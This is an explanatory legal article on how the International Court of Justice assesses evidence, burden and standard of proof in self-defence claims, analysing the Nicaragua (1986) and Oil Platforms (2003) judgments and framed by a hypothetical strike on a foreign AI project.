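# How the International Court of Justice tests evidence when states claim self-defence, and what that means for a strike on a suspected AI project

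## How a claim of self-defence comes to be judged after the event

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal court of the United Nations and hears disputes between states only. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen judges. A state that believes another has attacked it decides alone, often within days and on secret intelligence, whether to strike back. If the matter later comes before the Court, that state has to prove the facts it acted on. The judges rejected self-defence claims by the United States in 1986 and 2003 and by Uganda in 2005, each time partly because the state had not proved those facts. A government that bombed a suspected AI project abroad, on intelligence it could not disclose, would have the same burden of proof if the case reached the Court.

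### The ban on force and its exception

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, member states must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in their commentary *Article 51*, identify two exceptions that still matter. First, the Security Council may order or authorise force to keep the peace. Second, Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state may defend another only if the victim requests it.

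The two articles differ in scope, because an armed attack is a grave use of force and plenty of unlawful force falls below that threshold. Nolte and Randelzhofer accept that a state that suffers a lesser use of force may therefore defend itself on its own territory, respond by peaceful means or go to the Security Council, but may not strike across the border. They concede that this can leave the victim without effective protection, but argue that small incidents would otherwise grow into wars, and that a duty to respond proportionately is too vague to stop the escalation. By contrast, Judge Bruno Simma argued in a 2003 separate opinion that a state may use limited defensive force against hostile acts below the threshold. A separate opinion gives a judge's own reasons and is published with a judgment whose result the judge supports at least in part. The Court has kept to the narrower rule.

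The clearest statement of what a state claiming self-defence must show is in the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003), in a case Iran brought after the United States Navy destroyed Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf. Under paragraph 51, the United States had to show that it had suffered an armed attack, in the sense of one of the "most grave" uses of force, and that the attack was attributable to Iran. It also had to show that its use of force was necessary to answer the attack and proportionate, meaning not excessive in relation to the attack. The judges added that the platforms had to be a legitimate military target, but in paragraph 74 they treated the choice of target as one aspect of necessity and proportionality, which leaves four requirements.

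Attribution is often the hardest of these to show quickly. Nolte and Randelzhofer treat cyber attacks as the extreme case because a sufficiently destructive one can in principle count as an armed attack, yet the victim can seldom identify the attacker in the time it has to respond.

Necessity concerns whether a measure served to repel the attack at all, and proportionality concerns how far that measure could go. Neither permits force whose main purpose is to punish or deter. A state may use considerably more force than the attacker did if repelling the attack requires it, and may pursue invading troops back over the border. In *Oil Platforms* the United States asked for some latitude for a government that judges in good faith what its security requires. The judges refused in paragraph 73, where they called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". On that reading, a government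 cannot establish necessity just by showing that it sincerely believed it had to strike.

Anticipatory self-defence is force used before an expected attack has begun. States and scholars dispute whether and when it is lawful. Nolte and Randelzhofer wrote in 2012 that the Court had avoided taking a clear position on it.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle a fact. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a court treats a fact as established. The International Court of Justice treats the two separately. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a genocide case decided on 19 November 2026, the burden has its own heading at paragraph 79 and the standard has another at paragraph 80.

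A state that asserts a fact before the International Court of Justice must prove it. In a self-defence case, the burden usually falls on the state being sued, because that state asserts that an attack took place. Iran brought the *Oil Platforms* case, but the United States still had to prove that Iran had attacked it. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit a tanker, and Iran suggested that Iraq had fired it. In paragraph 57, the Court declined to choose between these accounts, because the United States would fail to meet its burden if the evidence was insufficient to show that Iran had fired the missile. A state can therefore lose on self-defence even if the Court never finds that it blamed the wrong country.

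The standard is much less settled. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, describes four that appear in the decisions of international courts, from the weakest to the strictest:

- prima facie: the evidence points towards the claim;
- more likely than not, which lawyers also call the preponderance of evidence or the balance of probabilities: the evidence for the claim outweighs the evidence against it;
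- clear and convincing: the claim is substantially more likely to be true than not;
- beyond reasonable doubt: the evidence makes the claim virtually indisputable.

Judges do not put numbers on these standards, but an example with a number shows why the choice of standard matters. Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence, the judges think it 60 per cent likely that state A fired the missile. Under the second standard, the court would find that A fired it. Under the fourth it would not, and under the third the claim would probably fail too, even though the evidence and the burden of proof are the same in each case.

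*Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards of proof in the Court's case law, rather than four. It also defines the prima facie standard differently from Green, treating evidence that one party puts forward and the other does not rebut as conclusive. Under that definition, a party that stays silent, perhaps to protect its sources, can lose to fairly weak evidence.

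Two texts govern how the Court works, and neither sets a standard of proof. The first is the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a treaty annexed to the Charter. Its one general phrase on the subject is in Article 53, which deals with a party that fails to appear. Before deciding for the other side, the judges must satisfy themselves that the claim is "well founded in fact and law", but the article does not specify how well founded it must be. The second text is the Rules of Court, which the judges make themselves. Its articles on evidence cover witnesses, experts, late documents and translation, and they set no threshold either. In *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (2015), Peter Tomka, a former President of the Court, and Vincent-Joël Proulx describe the Court's approach as flexible, with no rigid ranking of kinds of evidence and no restriction on what a party may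 submit.

The Court has defended this flexibility. When it set the compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for harm done during their armed conflict, it noted that the standard may "vary from case to case" and with the gravity of the acts alleged, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*. Green accepts this for international disputes in general, which differ too much for one threshold to suit them all, but not for self-defence. Whether an armed attack occurred is the same question in every self-defence case, so he thinks a state should face the same standard each time, preferably one the judges state explicitly. They had not done so when he wrote, and readers have to infer from the judgments which standard the Court applied.

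### Why a ruling comes late, if it comes

Nolte and Randelzhofer note that states invoke self-defence for almost every use of force without Security Council authorisation. But the Court, which began work in 1946, had dealt directly with such a claim in only two cases before 2005, by Green's count.

The main reason is that the Court can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, but that alone does not allow other states to sue it. Article 36 of the Statute provides three main ways to give consent. Two states can agree to refer a particular dispute to the Court. A treaty between them can provide that disputes about the treaty go to the Court. Or a state can make a standing declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and it may attach conditions.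 A government that expects to use force has little reason to consent once a dispute arises, so the applicant looks for consent that the other state gave years earlier, often for a different purpose.

Iran based the Court's jurisdiction on a commercial treaty. In 1955 Iran and the United States had signed a Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations and Consular Rights, which referred disputes over its interpretation or application to the Court. Neither government mentioned the treaty at the time of the attacks, as the judges observed in paragraph 37 of *Oil Platforms*. Iran's lawyers had to argue that destroying the platforms breached the treaty's guarantee of freedom of commerce. The United States replied that another article left each party free to take measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The judges reasoned, in paragraphs 41 and 42, that two states promising each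 other peace and friendship could not have meant this exception to cover unlawful force, so they had to decide whether the attacks were lawful self-defence.

When the court's jurisdiction comes from a treaty, it can decide only the part of the dispute that the treaty covers. The judges found that the American attacks on Iran's oil platforms did not qualify as self-defence, but still rejected Iran's claim. The platforms hit in the first attack were under repair and not producing oil. By the second attack, an American embargo had ended Iranian crude oil exports to the United States. The attacks therefore did not obstruct any commerce between the two countries' territories, so they did not breach the treaty.

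All this takes time. The United States attacked on 19 October 1987 and 18 April 1988, and Iran filed its application on 2 November 1992. The United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction, which suspended the main proceedings until the judges dismissed the objection on 12 December 1996. The United States filed a counter-claim in 1997, and written arguments continued into 2001. Hearings opened in February 2003, and the Court gave judgment on 6 November 2003, sixteen years after the first attack. One witness statement before the judges was made ten years after the events it described.

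The judges also depend on the evidence the parties choose to give them. No lower court has examined the facts first, and no appeal can correct a mistake. Tomka and Proulx call the Court's powers to call for evidence "vast-ranging", which fairly describes what it may request but not its power to enforce a request. Article 49 of the Statute allows the judges to call on a party to produce any document, but the only consequence the article provides for a refusal is that the Court takes "formal note" of it. Article 62 of the Rules repeats the power to call for evidence and adds no penalty. To have evidence gathered on the spot, the judges must apply to the government of the territory concerned under Article 44 of the Statute.

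Article 43 of the International Court of Justice's Statute may matter more to a state whose case rests on intelligence, because it requires that a certified copy of every document one party produces go to the other. The judges can close a hearing to the public, but the opposing state, which in a self-defence case is the state that was bombed, still receives the file. A government with good evidence may therefore prefer to lose the point rather than disclose it.

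The Court also has no police to enforce its judgments. Members of the United Nations undertake in Article 94 of the Charter to comply with judgments against them. If a state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such action, even if it is the state that lost the case.

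### The letter to the Security Council

A state that claims self-defence has to put its reasons in writing long before any lawsuit. Article 51 requires members to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council "immediately", and they do so by letter. The report has a political purpose. Self-defence is meant to be a stopgap until the Council acts, and the Council needs to know about a matter before it can take it over.

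In court, the letter becomes evidence of what the state thought it was doing. Both American letters in *Oil Platforms* are dated the day of the American attack they justify. The first came three days after a missile hit the tanker, and the second four days after an American warship struck a mine. The judges quoted both at length, in paragraphs 48 and 67, and took the claim of self-defence from them. The first letter named the missile attack, and the judges began with that attack. Both letters described the latest incident as one of a "series" of Iranian attacks, so the judges then asked, in paragraphs 62 to 64 and again in paragraph 72, which incidents made up the series and whether they amounted to an armed attack. The first letter, from October 1987, also gave reasons for targeting a platform, and in paragraph 74 the judges returned to the grounds given to the Council.

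Article 51 does not make such a letter legally binding. The United States relied more heavily on the missile attack before the Court than it had in 1987, and the judges allowed it to. But if a government changes its account of which attack it was answering, or who carried it out, its opponent can quote its earlier words against it. The government has to choose those words within days, when its investigation may have barely started.

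A state that sends no letter also takes a risk. In paragraph 200 of its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the Court held that the lack of a report "may be one of the factors indicating" whether the state itself believed it was acting in self-defence. Nolte and Randelzhofer found that states have reported more often since then.

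## Nicaragua v. United States (1986): a claim judged without the state that made it

In July 1979 the Sandinista movement overthrew President Anastasio Somoza Debayle and took power in Nicaragua. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid. It suspended the aid in January 1981 and ended it that April, saying that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas fighting the government of El Salvador. Later that year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began to support the contras, armed groups fighting the Sandinistas along the borders with Honduras and Costa Rica. In 1983 Congress openly set aside money for them.

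Early in 1984, mines exploded in and around three Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua counted twelve vessels damaged or destroyed, fourteen people wounded and two killed. It sued the United States in the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984, relying on the standing declarations by which both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The United States replied that it was acting in collective self-defence, at the request of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, against Nicaraguan aggression. It complained mainly that Nicaragua was supplying arms to the Salvadoran guerrillas. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court rejected that defence by twelve votes to three.

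The judges assessed the claim under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding. The American declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party that the decision would affect was also before the Court. El Salvador would have been affected and was not before the Court, so the judges held in paragraph 56 that they could not rule on breaches of the UN Charter. Self-defence depends on an armed attack under customary law as it does under Article 51 of the Charter, so lawyers also cite the judgment on Article 51. The judgment does not settle whether anticipatory self-defence is lawful, because nobody had raised the point, as the judges noted in paragraph 35.

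### The American withdrawal

The United States took part in the case for nine months, arguing that the Court had no jurisdiction. The judges ruled against it on 26 November 1984. On 18 January 1985 its representative wrote to the Court that this ruling was "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and that the United States would take no further part.

The State Department explained the decision the same day in its *Statement on the U.S. Withdrawal from the Proceedings Initiated by Nicaragua* (1985). Its main reason was that the case concerned "an inherently political problem". The department's Legal Adviser, Robinson (1985), repeated this in a letter to the *American Journal of International Law* and argued that the Charter gave such questions to the Security Council. Secrecy was another reason. A draft from December 1984 is in *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, a folder of White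 House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. According to the draft, much of the evidence of Nicaraguan aggression was highly sensitive intelligence, which the United States would not present in public or before a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

American officials were worried about revealing their sources before the dispute over jurisdiction began. A newspaper report from April 1984, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, quotes them as saying that their defence would suffer because they did not want to disclose secret intelligence sources.

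Manfred Lachs of Poland was the only one of the two Warsaw Pact judges still on the case by the time of the judgment. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Lachs*, Lachs (1986) quoted the American statement's passage on sensitive intelligence and called the episode "a strange occurrence". He wrote that states had already pleaded military secrecy before the Court, but this time a government had also implied that a judge's nationality made him unfit to see the evidence. He thought the suggestion unseemly because judges cut their ties with their governments when they join the Court.

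Lachs had a fair complaint, but with different judges, Article 43 of the Statute would still have required the United States to give Nicaragua a copy of every document it produced. The draft statement does not mention that rule, and it does not discuss a closed hearing or a case built only on material that the government could safely release.

The case continued after the United States withdrew from the proceedings. In paragraphs 27 and 28 of the judgment, the Court regretted that decision and held that an absent state remains a party and is bound by the judgment. In October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, but the Court held in paragraph 36 that this did not affect a case already filed.

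### Proving facts with one party absent

In paragraph 29 the judges held that Article 53 of the Statute, which deals with absent parties, required them to be as certain as in any other case. The facts had to be supported by "convincing evidence", so far as the nature of the case permitted. Scholars disagree about how strict a standard of proof that phrase implies.

The judges admitted in paragraph 30 that their own enquiries could not entirely make up for a missing party. They could have appointed a body to investigate under Article 50 of the Statute, but decided against it in paragraph 61 because investigators might have had to visit several countries, including the United States, which was refusing to appear. They worked instead from documents, press reports, official statements, sworn statements by ministers on both sides and testimony from Nicaragua's five witnesses. The judges questioned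 the witnesses at length, but no American lawyer cross-examined them.

To sort this material, the judges set out rules of evidence that the Court still uses. Under paragraph 62, press reports cannot prove a fact, however objective they seem, but they can corroborate other evidence. They can also show that a fact is public knowledge. Paragraph 63 adds a caution, now called the single-source rule, that many reports derived from one source have no more value as evidence than that source. If fifty newspapers report an arms shipment on the basis of the same official briefing, a court has only that briefing as evidence. The Court applied the rule again in *Oil Platforms* in 2003.

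The Court said that a statement by a senior official has particular value when it acknowledges facts unfavourable to his own state, and may amount to an admission (paragraph 64). It treated ministers' testimony in support of their own side "with great reserve" (paragraph 70), reasoning that a minister in a lawsuit about an armed conflict will probably identify with his country's interests. It disregarded witnesses' opinions about what had probably happened and gave little weight to hearsay (paragraph 68).

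The United States still got some material before the judges despite its absence. In September 1985 the State Department published *Revolution Beyond Our Borders*, a report on Nicaraguan intervention in Central America, and had copies sent to an official of the Court's Registry. It later circulated the report at the United Nations. Nicaragua's lawyers argued that the judges could not properly consider the report because nobody had filed it as evidence. The judges held in paragraph 73 that in the special circumstances they could use it "within limits", which they did not define. In paragraph 129, for instance, they cited its figures for Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras, 35 in 1981 and 68 in 1982.

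These rules worked against the United States in two ways. First, American secrecy did little to protect it from Nicaragua's accusations, because much of the covert programme was already public. For example, President Reagan said in a television interview in May 1984 that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. But a month earlier the Senate had heard that the director of the CIA had told its intelligence committee that the president had approved the plan, and had voted to cut off money for mining. Press reports filled in the details. In paragraph 80 the judges found it established that the president had authorised the operation and that people paid by the CIA had laid the mines.

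The Court also used the plea of self-defence as evidence against the United States. A state that claims self-defence ordinarily admits the act it is defending. Because the United States had never listed what it had done, the judges refused in paragraph 74 to treat its plea as a general admission, but they took it as recognition that some of the acts were its own.

To support its accusation against Nicaragua, by contrast, the United States needed evidence of its own, and it had released mostly official assertions. Secretary of State George Shultz said in a sworn statement that the government had "abundant evidence" of Nicaraguan support for the guerrillas. Under paragraph 70, his statement carried very little weight without that evidence.

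### What the judges found about the arms

The United States had published some of its material before it left the case. One collection reproduced papers captured from Salvadoran guerrilla groups in late 1980 and early 1981. The papers were written in cryptic language and often referred to "Lagos", which American officials said was a code name for Nicaragua. The judges wrote in paragraph 141 that they could not tell whether the officials were right without help from American experts, who might have testified if the United States had appeared. One undated paper did name Nicaragua as a country that aid would pass through, and the judges took it into account "for what it is worth".

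A background paper of July 1984 drew on intelligence but cited no specific reports, because of the risk to "sources and methods". Its only material evidence was a set of aerial photographs and a map of arms routes, reportedly from a guerrilla camp. The Court said in paragraph 142 of its judgment that the map did not by itself indicate that arms entered El Salvador from Nicaragua.

Much of the strongest evidence for the American account came from Nicaragua's side. David MacMichael, who had worked for the CIA from March 1981 to April 1983, testified for Nicaragua that American intelligence had detected no arms traffic from Nicaragua to El Salvador during that time, and that significant traffic could not have gone undetected. Under questioning by Judge Stephen Schwebel, the American member of the Court, he conceded that there was credible evidence of deliveries just before that period, in late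 1980 and very early 1981. He first said only that he could not rule out the Nicaraguan government's involvement, but finally agreed that in his opinion it had been involved. Nicaragua's foreign minister, by contrast, had sworn that his government had never supplied arms to either side in El Salvador.

A Nicaraguan record of a meeting in Managua on 12 August 1981 also suggested that arms had passed through Nicaragua. Thomas Enders, an American assistant secretary of state, asked the Nicaraguan leader Daniel Ortega to halt the flow of arms again, as Nicaragua had done that March. Ortega did not deny the earlier halt, and asked for American reports on the traffic so that he could control it. Enders refused, saying "We would compromise our sources." Ortega later told the *New York Times* that around that time Nicaragua had taken steps to stop such flights from using an airstrip. In paragraph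 151, the judges treated this as an admission that the airstrip existed, probably for carrying weapons, and took the speed of its closure as a strong sign that it had been used.

The judges inferred from these indications that some aid had reached the Salvadoran guerrillas from Nicaraguan territory up to the early months of 1981, although they had no full proof (para. 152). They described this aid as an intermittent flow of arms (para. 160).

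The judges called the evidence for the years after that "very weak" (paragraph 153). The United States was watching Nicaragua as a high priority and had extensive equipment for tracking traffic by air, sea and land, so the judges thought it would surely have discovered large shipments if they had continued. In paragraph 154 they offered two explanations for the lack of evidence. Either the flow was smaller and less frequent than the United States alleged, or it went on without the knowledge and against the will of Nicaragua's government.

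A third possibility was that the United States had found the shipments and was withholding the proof, as it had announced it would. MacMichael's evidence makes this less likely for the two years he served, but he had no access to intelligence after April 1983. The House Intelligence Committee, which did have access, judged "with certainty" in a May 1983 report that most of the arms communist countries sent to the guerrillas passed through Nicaragua with Sandinista help. The judges quoted the report in paragraph 137 but did not return to it when they called the evidence weak.

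The inference from silence had some support. A state can show a court a captured truck or boat without exposing an informant, and the judges observed that, as far as they knew, neither El Salvador nor the United States had managed to intercept the traffic.

The claim also failed on attribution. The judges held in paragraph 155 that a state's control over its territory does not prove it knew everything that happened there. The borders were mountain and jungle, and if El Salvador and the United States could not find the shipments, Nicaragua might not have found them either. The judges concluded in paragraph 160 that the evidence did not show the Nicaraguan government was responsible for any flow of arms before or after early 1981. For the earlier period, this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the airstrip, which Nicaragua's own leader said his side had closed, and with MacMichael's last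 answer. That answer was an opinion, however, which under paragraph 68 is not proof by itself.

### Why supplying arms was not an armed attack

The United States would have lost on self-defence even if it had proved the arms supplies. In paragraph 191, the judges distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from less grave ones. In paragraph 195, they applied this distinction to states that act through irregular fighters, relying on the Definition of Aggression that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. A state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands into another country and the "scale and effects" of their operation are serious enough that it would have been an armed attack, and not "a mere frontier incident", if regular troops had carried it out. The definition also covers a state's "substantial involvement" in such an operation.

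The judges held that giving rebels weapons, or logistical or other support, is not an armed attack, though it may still be unlawful as a use of force or as intervention in another state's affairs. They treated American support for the contras the same way. In paragraph 228 they found that arming and training the contras involved the use of force against Nicaragua, while giving them money was only intervention. In paragraph 230 they applied the rule to El Salvador and found that the flow of arms to rebels there would not have been an armed attack, even at its peak and even if the Nicaraguan government had taken part.

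Nicaraguan troops had also crossed into Honduras and Costa Rica, and the judges did attribute these incursions to Nicaragua (paragraph 164). But they said they knew so little about the circumstances or motives that it was difficult to decide whether the incursions amounted to an armed attack (paragraph 231). American lawyers with military records might have helped the court most on this point, had they taken part.

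Besides asking for help, the victim must itself declare that it has suffered an armed attack; under paragraphs 195 and 199, another state cannot make that assessment for it. El Salvador did both, but late. In the Security Council in April 1984, its representative complained of Nicaraguan intervention without mentioning an armed attack. On 15 August 1984, El Salvador asked to intervene in the case and declared that it had been the victim of "aggression and armed attack" since at least 1980. Nicaragua answered that El Salvador had never said so before. The Court refused the intervention at that stage without a hearing, but used the declaration as evidence of what El Salvador claimed. In paragraph 233, the judges noted that the declaration came long after the start of the American operations it was supposed to justify. In paragraph 235, they also counted against the United States its failure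 to send the Security Council an Article 51 report.

The Court also found, in paragraph 237, that the American measures were not necessary. El Salvador's government had beaten back the guerrillas' main offensive of January 1981 months before the United States began to act against Nicaragua. The Court found the mining of the ports and the attacks on oil installations disproportionate to the aid that the guerrillas had received.

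Nicaragua argued that the United States was using self-defence only as a pretext for overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The judges did not need to decide whether this was true, because they held in paragraph 127 that a state that meets the conditions for self-defence keeps that right even if it also has a political motive, and even if that motive is the stronger one.

### Schwebel's dissent and the later charge of fraud

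Schwebel, Shigeru Oda of Japan and Sir Robert Jennings of the United Kingdom voted against rejecting the self-defence claim. Schwebel attached a 227-paragraph factual appendix to his dissent, which the International Court of Justice (1986) published with the judgment. He concluded from the public record that Nicaragua had given the Salvadoran guerrillas major and sustained support, and that this was legally equivalent to an armed attack.

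The majority and Judge Schwebel, in dissent, read some of the same documents differently. In 1983 Nicaragua proposed draft treaties under which the parties would stop, "should such be the case", any military aid to the forces fighting in El Salvador. Schwebel lists the drafts as a step that observers interpreted as an offer to end Nicaraguan support for the rebellion in return for American concessions. The majority noted the drafts in paragraph 139 but did not treat them as an admission.

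Schwebel also criticised the Court's decision not to investigate. In a passage of his dissent quoted in *Evidence, the Court, and the Nicaragua Case* (Highet, 1987), he pointed out that in 1984 the judges had answered American doubts about fact-finding by citing their "considerable powers" to obtain evidence. The judges then made little use of those powers on the disputed arms traffic. The criticism is reasonable, although the Court cannot compel a government to hand over intelligence, and the United States had already refused to share its own.

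Jennings agreed with the majority that supplying arms is not an armed attack by itself, but thought it could be an important part of one when a state was involved in other ways too. He also worried that the majority's rule barred a state facing serious but indirect force from using force in reply, even though that state could not count on the Security Council to act.

Schwebel returned to the case in 2012 with *Celebrating a Fraud on the Court*, a comment in the *American Journal of International Law*. He charged that Nicaragua had misled the judges by falsely testifying that it was not arming the guerrillas. Paul Reichler, one of Nicaragua's lawyers in the case, replied in the same journal that year. His main argument was that the result did not depend on that testimony, because the judges had held that supplying arms would not have been an armed attack.

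Nicaragua's own witness had contradicted its foreign minister in open court, so there was reason to doubt the government's denials even in 1985. But in paragraph 230 the Court assumed for the sake of argument that the government took part, and still rejected the American claim. False testimony about the government's role could therefore have affected the findings in paragraph 160 without affecting the outcome.

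### Whether a fuller record could have changed the result

If the United States had stayed in the case and opened its files, the judges might well have found that arms kept flowing after early 1981 and that the Nicaraguan government was responsible. Its experts could have explained the captured papers, and its lawyers could have cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses. Highet (1985), in *Litigation Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the Nicaragua Case*, thought the United States had thrown away that chance to cross-examine. He called its position "no win" because it had dismissed the proceedings as improper and could hardly rely on a judgment in its favour.

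To satisfy paragraph 195, though, the United States would have had to prove more than arms supplies. In his statement, Shultz also alleged that the guerrillas had command headquarters in Nicaragua and that the Nicaraguan government helped to plan their operations. With proof of this, American lawyers could have argued that Nicaragua was substantially involved in sending armed bands into El Salvador. This was probably their best argument, but it depended on the evidence they were least willing to show, since proof of who planned an operation tends to come from informants and intercepted messages.

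Better intelligence could not have solved the problem of timing. El Salvador asked for help too late, unless it had also asked secretly in 1981. Better proof of deliveries in 1980 would have strengthened the case that Nicaragua was behind the offensive, but that offensive had already failed when the United States began to act.

The United States also lost on some points that did not depend on the arms. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, fourteen of the fifteen judges, including Schwebel, held that the United States had acted unlawfully by not warning shipping about the mines. Oda and Jennings joined another majority of fourteen, which found that the mining breached a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries.

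The United States may have hurt its case more by not arguing the law than by withholding its files. In 1986 there was no settled answer to how much support for rebels amounts to an armed attack, and the judges decided the question without any American pleading on the merits. Still, five of the twelve judges in the majority would have had to change their votes for the outcome to change. One of the twelve, Lachs, wished the Court had examined the aid to the Salvadoran guerrillas in more detail.

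## Oil Platforms (2003): the missile, the mine and the platforms

The United States withdrew from the *Nicaragua* case, but it took part in the whole case that Iran brought over its oil platforms. It submitted satellite images, expert reports, captured documents and witness statements, but failed to prove that Iran had carried out either of the two attacks it said it was responding to. The judges also held that destroying the platforms would not have been lawful self-defence even if Iran had been responsible.

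### Two attacks on ships and two on platforms

Iran and Iraq were at war from September 1980 until the summer of 1988. In 1984 Iraq began to attack ships in the Persian Gulf, notably tankers carrying Iranian oil. In the "Tanker War" that followed, missiles, mines, aircraft and warships hit vessels of many countries, including neutral ones. Both sides laid mines, according to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003). Kuwait feared that Iran was targeting its merchant ships and asked outside powers to reflag some of them. Eleven took the American flag, and from July 1987 the United States Navy escorted American-flagged ships through the Gulf.

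One of the eleven was the tanker *Sea Isle City*. On 16 October 1987 it had just finished an escorted voyage when a missile struck it near a Kuwaiti oil terminal, damaging the ship and injuring six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran. Three days later, four American destroyers approached platform R-7 in Iran's Reshadat complex, warned its crew by radio and opened fire after they had left. Americans then boarded and searched the platform and blew up what remained. The ships went on to a second platform, R-4, and severely damaged that too.

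On 14 April 1988 an American warship, the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine in international waters near Bahrain while returning from escorting a convoy. The explosion injured ten sailors, one seriously, but killed nobody. Four days later American forces attacked two more Iranian complexes, Salman and Nasr, again after giving a warning. The crew on Nasr left, while on Salman some people began to leave and others opened fire. Iran said both complexes were out of action for about four years. The raids were part of a larger operation, Praying Mantis, in which American forces also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other naval vessels and aircraft.

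Iran denied firing the missile and laying the mine. It suggested that Iraq had done both, and argued that Iraq had an interest in drawing other countries into the war.

### The evidence about the missile

In February 1986 Iranian forces captured much of the Fao peninsula, a strip of Iraqi land at the head of the Gulf, including three Iraqi missile sites. The United States claimed to have found a fourth site nearby on Iranian soil. It argued that Iran had hit the tanker with a Silkworm, a Chinese-made anti-ship missile, fired from the Fao area. To prove this, it had to show that the missile was a Silkworm, that Iran had working launchers in the area, and that the missile came from that direction. The judges found the evidence for each point too weak.

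The Court had no fragments of the missile because the United States had been unable to recover any. American military analysts had examined fragments from similar attacks in early 1987, and an independent expert relied on their work in a statement of March 1997 that identified the weapon as a land-launched Silkworm. In paragraph 59 of its judgment, the Court described evidence about other missiles as "suggestive, but no more".

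As evidence of the launchers, the United States produced satellite and aerial images of the four alleged sites and an expert report explaining them. Iran replied that the fighting had wrecked the captured sites, and its own experts thought the installations in the images looked nothing like a normal Silkworm site. Even with the help of experts from both sides, the judges did not find the images clear enough to establish that Iran had missile-firing equipment there (paragraph 58). Nothing in the judgment indicates whether the United States had sharper images that it chose not to show.

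The evidence for the missile's direction depended on one Kuwaiti military officer, who gave his statement in May 1997, almost ten years after the attack. He said he had seen a missile pass overhead, and the tanker was hit "minutes later", but he had not seen the launch, which was too far away, or the impact. He signed the statement in English and Arabic, but the Arabic version did not give the missile's bearing, the detail that pointed to Fao. The judges concluded that the witness evidence "cannot be relied upon".

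The officer might have been able to explain the missing bearing, but he did not testify in court because both governments had decided not to call witnesses at the hearings (paragraph 15). If American officials had taken his statement in October 1987, the judges could not have objected to its age.

The experts also disagreed about the Silkworm missile's range and flight path. The United States put the range at about 105 kilometres and said that the missile flies straight until it nears its target. Iran put the range at 95 kilometres at most and said that the missile could follow a curved or dog-leg path, so one that passed overhead from the direction of Fao need not have been launched there. The judges did not choose between the experts. Several models existed, with different ranges and settings, and nobody had shown which one hit the ship.

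About three months before the attack, President Ali Khamenei had announced that Iran would attack the United States if it did not leave the region. The judges found in paragraph 60 that this could not show that Iran had carried out any particular later attack. The United States also pointed out that Lloyd's Maritime Information Service, the General Council of British Shipping and *Jane's Intelligence Review* had all blamed Iran. The judges did not know what evidence these claims were based on, and they repeated the single-source rule from *Nicaragua*.

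The United States also offered evidence against the theory that Iraq had fired the missile from the air. Its radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf at the time of the attacks. The judges noted this in paragraph 56 but did not return to it when they weighed the evidence. In paragraph 61 they concluded that the evidence of Iranian responsibility was "not sufficient".

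In *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* (2003), Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge on the case, objected that the Court had examined each piece of evidence on its own. He thought the pieces together might show that the United States had reasonably assumed Iran was responsible. He pointed out that Iran denied ever attacking neutral shipping, despite what he considered overwhelming evidence that it had. He would also have given more weight to Khamenei's threat, as evidence of Iran's intentions, and to the public sources, which seafarers in the Gulf trusted.

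The threat and the earlier fragments do make an Iranian launch more likely, and the judges could have acknowledged that. But while the majority asked whether Iran had in fact attacked, Buergenthal asked whether the United States had good reason to believe that Iran was attacking it, which he thought was the right question under the treaty on which the case was based. A government could meet his test without being able to prove the attack.

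### Why the Court did not decide who fired

Because the burden of proof was on the United States, the judges never had to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile (paragraph 57). Iran did not have to prove that Iraq had fired it, name an Iraqi launch site or explain how an Iraqi missile had reached Kuwait. It only had to show that the American evidence left too much doubt. The burden is especially hard to meet when more than one state could have carried out an attack, as in the Gulf, because the state that used force must show that the state it hit was the attacker.

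The state claiming self-defence should bear the risk of error because self-defence is an exception to the ban on force. If uncertainty about the attacker favoured the state that struck back, a government could bomb a country on a suspicion that nobody could disprove. However, a state that really was attacked may lose its case because the attacker hid the evidence well.

### The evidence about the mine

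The evidence that Iran had laid the mine was much stronger. In the days after the explosion, Belgian and Dutch mine-clearing forces and the United States Navy found several moored mines in the same area. Their serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, in particular those on the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded the year before. The United States said it had caught the vessel laying mines. Iran admitted that the vessel carried mines but said it was only transporting them to another area. Iran also claimed that it had laid mines solely for defence, in the Khor Abdullah channel, although American evidence suggested that it had laid them more widely.

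In paragraph 71 the International Court of Justice described the matching serial numbers as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, so proof that Iran had laid other mines did not establish that it had laid this one.

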